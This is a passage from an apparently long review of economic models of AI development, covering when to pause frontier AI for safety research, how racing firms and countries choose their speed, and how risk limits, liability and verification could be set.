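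Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harm would cause a loss of 5 per period, and both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. If people learn by using AI and can abandon it afterwards, the limit rises to 33 percent. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.5. The planner then learns whether AI is harmful and continues only if it is not, for an expected gain of 0.7 in the second period. Adoption is therefore worthwhile, with an expected net gain of 0.2.

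If adoption is irreversible, a planner who learns by using AI should adopt it in only some uses. At a 15 percent chance of harm, that means adopting it in about 71 percent of uses and holding back on the rest in case of bad news, whereas a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt it everywhere. At 22 percent, the planner who learns should still try AI in about 44 percent of uses, although one who expected to learn nothing would not adopt it at all.

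Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without any adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table gives his results for how learning changes first-period adoption. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI even without learning anything.

| Where the evidence comes from | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Using the technology | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
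| The lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Neither kind of learning works for every harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the lab as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A school that tests an AI tutor for a month may see students cheat and lose motivation but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

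Gans's case for faster adoption requires society to survive the harm it learns from. He has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which people can still change course in the second period. If the harm is extinction, there is no second period, so using the system would reveal the danger too late for anyone to act on it, and the case for experimenting would disappear. A planner could still learn from using weaker systems, to the extent that their faults resemble those of stronger ones.

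### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model an AI company that decides each period how far to scale its technology and can never scale back. The company learns something each time it scales up, and it may also learn something by staying at one level while time passes. Scaling to learn risks locking in a dangerous technology, while waiting to learn delays the benefits of a good one. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by scaling.

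A regulator wants to steer the company but knows less than the company does. The regulator also can't be sure what the company is learning or how much the company cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume only that the company is keener to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, and it forbids the company from going further. It recalculates the limit as evidence comes in. Below the limit, the company may do as it likes and pays no tax.

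The speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better for society under the least favorable combination of what the company knows and wants. The company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the path the regulator would choose for itself. No rule can therefore guarantee society more than that path would give, and the speed limit guarantees that much. If the company scales up to the limit, society gets the regulator's path. If the company stops short, it must have seen bad news or want to keep its options open, and because it is more willing to take risks than society, society would want it to stop there too.

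Some other rules give the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that only the speed limit is also time-consistent. Under any of the others, the regulator would at some point prefer to rewrite the rule, and a company that foresaw this could change its behavior to influence the revision.

In the example at the start of this section, the regulator would hold the company at the current level for the year of tests, then raise the limit if the system passed. Even after the limit rose, the company could refuse to advance if it had private evidence of danger. But if its private evidence showed that the system was safe, it would still have to wait for the tests, and society would lose 1 from the delay.

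The guarantee protects against the regulator's ignorance of the company, but not against poor evidence about the technology. If the regulator's tests miss a danger, the limit will rise too soon. The model also assumes that a harmful technology lowers welfare in each period without ending the process, so there is always a later period in which to use what scaling has revealed. Useful evidence about extinction risk would have to come from tests and warning signs at levels of scaling that people survive.

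Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. What people have learned about how these systems work is evidence, but the absence of a catastrophe over a handful of model generations adds very little to it, as the example with five increments shows. Waiting could also be worthwhile because it gives people time to make a dangerous technology safer, which Koh and Sanguanmoo consider in an extension.

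## Deciding whether to pause for safety research

In the option-value examples, waiting helped because tests showed whether a system was dangerous. Waiting can also make a system less dangerous, if researchers use the time to find better ways of controlling it. Suppose staying at the current capability level is worth 100. The next increment is worth 110 if all goes well, but it carries a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Going ahead now is worth 0.88 × 110, or 96.8, so staying at the current level is better. If two years of safety research would halve the risk and each year of delay lowers the increment's value by 1, going ahead after two years is worth 0.94 × 108, or 101.5, which is better than either going ahead now or never going ahead.

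But a pause is worthwhile only if the research lowers the risk enough. If the risk were still 12 percent after two years, going ahead would be worth only 95. A planner therefore needs to know how much risk a month of research removes and how much builds up in the meantime.

### The value of a month of delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts both into one formula. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives: adding an amount s to the stock multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−s), so adding 0.69 halves it. Three quantities then determine whether a short pause lowers the risk:

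- m, the monthly growth of safety knowledge during the pause
- A, the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues as planned
- w, the hazard of standing still, which is the current model's state hazard per month

During a pause of one month, the developer trains nothing stronger, so there is no step hazard. The current model stays in use and adds w to the cumulative hazard. The research adds m to safety knowledge, which removes a fraction of about m from all later hazard and so saves m · A. The net saving is

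value of a month = m · A − w

A pause of δ months saves a total of (m · A − w) × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m. The second factor is smaller than δ because each month of research leaves less hazard to remove in the next. Both formulas assume that the developer follows the original path at the original pace after the pause.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan applies the formula to the takeoff introduced earlier, which runs from full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts.

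| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk if assessors estimate it and the government caps it | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Part of the hazard that is state hazard | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of research | 8.3% | Gan's fit to the 40% figure |

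Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 40 percent figure is for a system of outside assessors, which Gan treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of computing power and no growth in computing power. He then calculates that research must have a productivity of 8.3 percent a month for such a pause to leave a 40 percent risk.

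Gan calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The AI Futures Project describes its proposals as tentative and says it worked them out in "the better part of a week".

### A 12-month pause

At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386, w is 0.00235 a month and m is 0.0861. The first month of a pause is therefore worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117.

Over a 12-month pause, safety knowledge grows by 1.03, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, lowering it from 1.386 to 0.493. The current model adds 0.018 during the pause, bringing the total hazard to 0.511. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − exp(−0.511), or 40 percent.

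Gan chose m to produce this result, so it is not evidence that a pause would work. The formula is more useful for seeing how the result changes with the inputs. If the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, the first month of a pause lowers the risk as long as m is above w/A, or 0.0017, which is about a fiftieth of the research productivity Gan assumes.

People who think AI is much safer can use the same calculation, because a lower risk at full speed reduces both A and w. If the pause removes the same proportion of the hazard in each case, it lowers a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, a 10 percent risk to 3.8 percent and a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent.

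Longer pauses would lower the risk, but not to zero. By Gan's numbers, a two-year pause would leave an 18 percent risk, a three-year pause 8.5 percent and a five-year pause 3.4 percent. No pause at the usual research share could bring the risk below about 2.7 percent, because the first model stays in use while researchers learn to make it safer. These figures assume that research stays equally productive for years without any stronger models to study.

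### Early and late pauses

The table shows the value of a month at different points in the full-speed takeoff, calculated from Gan's formulas with safety research at its usual share.

| Month | Hazard still ahead, A | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
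| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month's pause reduces risk more when taken early, and after month 15.9 a pause raises the risk. Most of the danger still lies ahead at that point, but the current model has become so dangerous that using it for another month adds more risk than the research removes. This result applies only to pauses in which the model keeps running, because a developer who could switch it off would avoid that added risk.

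How the developer uses the spare computing power matters less than one might expect. In Gan's model, moving all the capability researchers' computing power to safety research gives safety eleven times its usual amount, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Such a pause helps until month 16.7. If all the computing power goes to customers instead, learning continues at half speed and a pause helps until month 14.8.

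One argument for pausing later is that stronger models may make safety research more productive, which is why Bostrom advises developers to pause only once they can build superintelligence. Another is that methods developed on weak models may stop working on strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still works by the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
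|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both things are true, and even then it lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points more than pausing at once, which lowers it by 45. At month 9.2, half of the takeoff's 18 months have passed, but capability has covered less than a fifth of its range because most of the progress comes at the end. So these numbers give little support to pausing just before the final system. In a slower takeoff of 36 months, the best start in the last case moves to month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by about 6 points.

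### If the research achieves nothing

When m is zero, the value of a month is −w, so a pause only adds danger. Slowing down has the same problem. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of the usual 50 percent, lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30, so the developer spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones. Gan finds that this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless. A rule that makes developers do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it causes the most delay near the end, when the state hazard is highest.

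An early pause can lower the risk even then. The formula assumes that the developer resumes at the original pace, but in the scenario computing power doubles every six months. After a year's pause the developer has four times as much, which doubles the speed of research at first. The developer then passes through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause and finishes only 5.2 months later. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster climb removes 0.201, so the risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk, because the model that stays in use is too dangerous by then.

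### Restarting with stored-up computing power

The same growth in computing power is behind a common objection to pausing. Critics worry about an overhang, in which chips pile up during the pause and make the restart dangerously fast. The AI Futures Project warns that this could happen when an international agreement ends, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the hazard of each step changes with the developer's speed. Gan assumes that it doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for a higher hazard when steps are hurried. The table applies both assumptions to a 12-month pause at the start with the usual amount of safety research. In the last row, doubling the speed doubles the hazard of each step.

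| What happens to computing power and step hazard | Risk if research achieves nothing | Risk if research works as Gan assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power stands still | 76% | 40% |
| It grows, and speed does not affect step hazard | 70% | 52% |
| It grows, and faster steps are more dangerous | 78% | 59% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every case. If research works, the computing power stored up during the pause cancels much, but not all, of the benefit. Even when speed does no direct harm, a faster restart leaves researchers less time to learn during scaling, which raises the risk from 40 to 52 percent. If research achieves nothing and faster steps are more dangerous, the pause raises the risk, as the critics argue.

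A developer can avoid the problem by restarting slowly. After a year's pause, it needs only one eighth of its computing power to follow the original schedule, instead of one half. The rest can serve customers or go to safety research, and the 40 percent result holds again. This requires the developer not to use the spare computing power to catch up, so a pause agreement also needs to cover the restart.

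### What delay costs

Gan's formula counts only the danger from AI. Damon Binder's deployment model, which Gan cites as an earlier version of the same trade-off, also counts other dangers that a superintelligent system could end, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Let b be the yearly hazard from these sources and g the yearly rate at which research lowers the risk of deployment. Society should then wait until the deployment risk has fallen to

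b / (b + g)

With b at 0.1 percent and g at 10 percent, society should deploy the system once the risk reaches about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, that takes about 30 years. With b at 1 percent, the cutoff is 9 percent and the wait is about 8 years.

A government that fears for its own survival may use a much higher b than humanity as a whole should. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique with such a government can raise the danger, because the technique might lower the risk enough for the government to deploy the system but not enough for deployment to be good for everyone.

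Delay also postpones cures. If we count only people alive today, we should add roughly their death rate to w, since those who die during a pause miss the benefits. If they have an average of 40 years left, that rate is about 0.2 percent a month. This barely matters in Gan's scenario, because the first month of a pause is worth 0.117. But if the risk at full speed were below about 2.4 percent, the deaths during the pause would outweigh the hazard that research removed.

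Houlden's extension of Jones counts the lost economic growth instead. In one exercise, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction while people use it. A six-month pause reduces that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent.

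Houlden is less favourable to pausing than Gan, largely because he assumes that research achieves much less. Six months of research removes 5 to 10 percent of the danger in his exercise, compared with 40 percent in Gan's.

When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the yearly risk fell exponentially during the pause. At a rate of 10 percent a year, a 5-year pause lowers the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He first concluded that no pause was worthwhile unless the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low, but a coding error, which he later corrected, had made him understate the case for a pause.

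### Spending money instead of time

A society that does not pause can still pay for more safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much of GDP should go to making it safer. His rule is

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent increase in spending, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes V about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 percent, the right side of the equation is 1.8 percent.

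His main case has a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. He gives future generations no weight except in the last row.

| Case | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
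| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the inputs. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

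The spending shares in this March 2025 draft look too high for the risks they are meant to address. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of a GDP of $85,000 per person for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The formula seems to compare the lives saved with one year's spending instead of all ten. When all ten years are counted, the best spending in the main case is zero. An initial risk of 5 percent justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a risk of 10 percent justifies 15.8 percent. Very large spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent.

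Money may also be a poor substitute for time. In Gan's scenario, giving safety research all of a developer's computing power, twenty times the usual amount, makes safety knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast. If returns diminish that quickly, a society that wants much more of it before the next increment has to wait.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a small real example of such a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it "very substantial" in a race where leading US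 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Delaying one training run gives safety researchers more time only if it also delays the dangerous systems, which it may not do if other capability research continues. By Gan's numbers, stopping all progress for six weeks at the start of a takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 71 percent, while postponing the takeoff by one week would lower it by less than a percentage point.

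Delays add up when a rule applies to every new model. Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days, while the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for the industry would delay it by 126 days. The delays are not longer because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

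Safety knowledge can also grow faster without a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, which raises m directly.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. They disagree mainly about m, the productivity of safety research. On Gan's figure, a two-year pause would still leave an 18 percent risk, which favours Lifland. But Gan derived the figure from the AI Futures Project's own judgments, so it is not independent support.

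## Comparing the developer's stopping point with the planner's

Companies such as Anthropic, not planners, decide whether to train the next model. A company can do its calculations correctly and still stop much later than a planner would.

For an increment that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent, Jones's planner accepts a hazard of up to about 1.67 percent, because a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If the increment also raises a developer's profits by 10 percent, and the developer counts a catastrophe only as the end of those profits, the developer accepts a hazard of up to about 10 percent, six times the planner's limit.

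### Where the gap comes from

The factor of six arises because the developer leaves out the value of the lives lost. People who die lose far more than the goods they would have bought, but the developer counts only the lost sales.

Competition widens the gap. If half of the 10 percent comes from customers who leave a rival, the developer still counts all of it, but society gains nothing from that half because the rival loses what the developer gains.

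Limited liability matters for disasters that people survive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $100 billion from an increment that has a 2 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $400 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $1.1 trillion it would then be worth, so its own expected loss is at most $22 billion, and it goes ahead.

Leaving out customers' gains can instead make a developer too cautious. If competitors copy each advance quickly, an increment that raises consumption by 10 percent may raise the developer's profits by only 1 percent. The developer then refuses any hazard above about 1 percent, although the planner would accept 1.67 percent.

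### Two developers and a shared hazard

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the leading firm's capability and disappears once both firms have stopped, which makes it a pure step hazard.

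Each firm wants to continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from another step exceeds the hazard. That gain depends on the rival's position. A monopolist, whose rival never left the starting point, has no customers to win and stops relatively early. A firm level with its rival goes further because it assumes the rival will stay where it is and expects each step to win customers. That assumption is wrong as long as the rival is also advancing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier always ends between these two stopping points.

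To compare the developer's stopping point with the planner's, suppose each increment raises consumption and the value of the market by 10 percent. The first increment carries a hazard of about 1 percent, and the hazard rises by about a tenth with each further increment. A firm that moves one increment ahead of an equal rival also raises its market share from 50 to 55 percent.

| Who decides | Increments taken | Hazard of the last one | Total risk |
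|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with logarithmic utility | 4 | 1.6% | 5% |
| Two firms that choose together | 23 | 10% | 59% |
| Two rivals, lower limit | 23 | 10% | 60% |
| Two rivals, upper limit | 30 | 20% | 85% |

In this example, leaving out the value of life does more harm than competition does. Two firms that cooperated perfectly would still scale AI almost six times as far as the planner would.

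The upper limit follows from backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose both firms have reached the limit and one stops. The other, now alone, would gain less from another step than it would lose from the hazard, so it stops too. A firm at the limit therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop immediately. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival doesn't take another step, and even then its own step isn't worth the hazard. Both firms can work this out in advance, so neither plans to go past the limit.

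The argument fails if stopping is reversible, because a rival could then threaten to start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could prolong a race or lead both firms to stop earlier.

The result also changes if the hazard persists after the firms stop. As in the general rule, each firm then compares its gain with the capitalised rise in the state hazard. If an increment adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard and the firm discounts at 3 percent, the firm loses 2.5 percent of its value when the hazard is already 1 percent a year, but only 1 percent when it is 7 percent. Firms that already face a high hazard therefore lose a smaller share of their value with each increment, and race for longer.

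### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The two obstacles in their model are that firms may learn too late that a rival has stopped and may doubt that the rival will ever stop.

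If a firm stops and its rival is slow to notice, the firm loses customers in the meantime, and the hazard continues because the rival is still advancing. If detection is slow enough, racing until catastrophe becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by stopping alone. If time in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example is measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent a year, and a year of racing carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing until catastrophe is then an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 years on average, so slow detection alone is a weak explanation for a race that dangerous.

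Doubt about the rival matters more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If detection takes two years on average, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give three zones for the same example:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent, both race until catastrophe in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may race forever or may stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first.
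- Above 17 percent, endless racing between two willing firms becomes unlikely. At even odds, its probability is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the chance of catastrophe within a year were 42 percent, the firms would race forever unless each saw at least a 44 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop.

Faster detection doesn't always help. It makes stopping first safer, but a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the original example, firms that put the chance at about 8 percent can agree to stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years, but not if it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years. If detection takes less than 7 months, it is safe enough for a willing firm to stop first.

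### When developers can slow down and restart

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. The hazard is zero while the leading firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached, and it rises as the firm moves further above that level. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

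Suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent, and safety research advances at half of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 2.5 percent a year, which is half the difference between 20 and 15. If the hazard of racing is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above 10 percent, which is half of 20, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

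Faster safety research lowers both limits. At four fifths of the firms' top speed, the limits would be 1 and 4 percent. But even the lower limit reflects only the firms' profits. If consumption grew in line with industry profits, a planner who values a year of life at six years of consumption would want the slower pace at any hazard above about 0.4 percent a year. In the original example, voluntary restraint therefore fails at hazards between 0.4 and 2.5 percent, even though the planner would want the slower pace.

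Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival sees it. With a discount rate of 8 percent and a hazard of 5 percent a year, pacing can still be sustained even if firms can hide new models for up to about six years. At a hazard of 3 percent, that limit falls to about 14 months.

### More rivals and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. As the number of firms grows, the industry moves resources from safety to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that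 a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Past the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms.

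Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. Three companies go through the 18-month takeoff from the earlier pause calculations, and each chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. If one rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent. A racing company requires 8.3 percent, made up as follows:

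| Reason to refuse a month of delay | Hazard reduction required |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| The company counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| Delay lowers its chance of winning the prize | 7.5% |

Under the common rule, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent. The 7.5 percent is not a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the 18-month race. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a racing company requires only 1.7 percent.

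Competition matters far more in Gan's model than in the example with 23 and 30 increments, because the companies make different decisions. Gan's companies always complete the takeoff and choose only its speed. A common rule can make them go slowly, but it gives them no reason to stop for the sake of other people's lives.

### When stopping alone lowers the risk

A developer that stops alone removes the hazard of its own later models, but a less careful rival may take the lead. Let A be the cumulative hazard of the developer's remaining path. The rival's cumulative hazard is R₀ if it stays behind and R₁ if it takes the lead. Suppose the rival needs T months to reach the developer's present level, and safety knowledge that the rival can use grows by m a month. Stopping alone then lowers the total risk if

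R₁ · e^(−mT) < A + R₀

The left side is the rival's hazard after T months of extra safety research, and the right side is the hazard if the developer continues. For simplicity, the condition leaves out the state hazard of the developer's existing model and any chance that the rival stops too.

In the table, A is 0.1 and safety knowledge grows by 2 percent a month.

| The rival | Months to catch up | Risk if the developer continues | Risk if it stops |
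|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous in the lead, harmless while behind | 12 | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Twice as dangerous in the lead, harmless while behind | 12 | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Twice as dangerous in the lead, harmless while behind | 36 | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Twice as dangerous in the lead, half as dangerous again while behind as in the lead | 12 | 18.1% | 14.6% |

In the last row, the rival's hazard is 0.2 in the lead and 0.1 while behind. Stopping lowers the risk in this case because the rival is already dangerous while behind. Whether stopping helps therefore depends on whether a follower's systems are themselves dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that only the frontier is dangerous, so R₀ is zero, and handing the lead to a careless rival can easily raise the risk. In Gan's model of three companies, each company's systems carry their own hazard. If one company almost stops its capability research,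 the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. It would still fall to about 61 percent if the other two didn't respond, so most of the benefit comes from the hazard the company no longer adds.

Economists disagree about how rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down if the commitment is credible. Gan finds that with three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's value, and speed up if it is worth less.

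Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the takeoff model to two countries. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader's methods and has less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader pauses for those 12 months to do safety research and then resumes, the global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. This assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until the follower also finishes, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

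Slowing down at the wrong time can be worse than not slowing down. Under the first assumption, a monthly risk ceiling that applies only in the leading country lowers that country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling delays the leader most near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up.

Supporters of racing often argue that "if we don't build it, then they will", as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts it. In the condition's terms, they expect R₁ to be large and T to be short. Many also care about who wins. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The paper argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence,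 offers most of the same benefits at much less risk.

Neither side has good estimates of the rival's hazard, and developers are poor judges of it. Three developers can each believe that the other two are more careless and use this to justify continuing, although at least one of them must be wrong. A developer that makes this argument should therefore have evidence about its rivals' safety practices and how quickly they could catch up.

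### Verification, liability and agreements

Verification helps most when it reveals what companies are building before they release it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and track their unreleased models. Rivals would then detect a secret acceleration sooner, so each company would gain less from attempting one.

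In Gan's model, audits of safety work reduce risk much less without a common rule on speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

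Liability could make a developer count other people's losses. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* notes that firms would find it easier to sustain a slower pace if they counted any of the social losses. But nobody can sue after extinction, so a government would have to charge for the hazard in advance. In the opening example, charging the developer five times its value multiplied by the hazard would make its limit match the planner's. A company worth $1 trillion would pay $50 billion for a 1 percent hazard and would still go ahead, because it expects to gain $100 billion. At 1.67 percent, the charge and its own expected loss would together equal the gain. If customers received most of the benefit, the same charge would stop some increments that a planner would approve.

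An agreement between countries has to deter secret advances without imposing burdens that outweigh the benefits of cooperation. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a country, because its expected payoff from a secret advance is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about what it gets from cooperating.

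That chance becomes more expensive to maintain as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years a secret program could catch up in less than 6 months instead of 12, and inspectors would have to find it sooner. In the example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to about 25. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, so an agreement between near equals needs much more monitoring.

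Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. With the takeoff scenario's own risks, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart its own program, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower.

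## Writing the answer as a risk limit and checking it

An inspector can't directly measure a planner's stopping point, because capability has no agreed unit and the benefits of increasing it further can only be forecast. To enforce the stopping point, a regulator has to turn it into a risk limit that outsiders can at least estimate, and specify the event, companies and period it covers.

### Five forms of limit

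| Form | What it restricts | How a developer can comply and still take too much risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cutoff | The chance of catastrophe from one decision | Apply it afresh to every new model |
| Hazard per increment | The hazard of each step | Split one large step into several small ones |
| Monthly ceiling | The hazard in any one month | Stay just under the ceiling for years |
| Cumulative budget | The hazard added up over a whole period | Use it up early, leaving nothing for models still in use |
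| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Run a badly controlled model just below the threshold |

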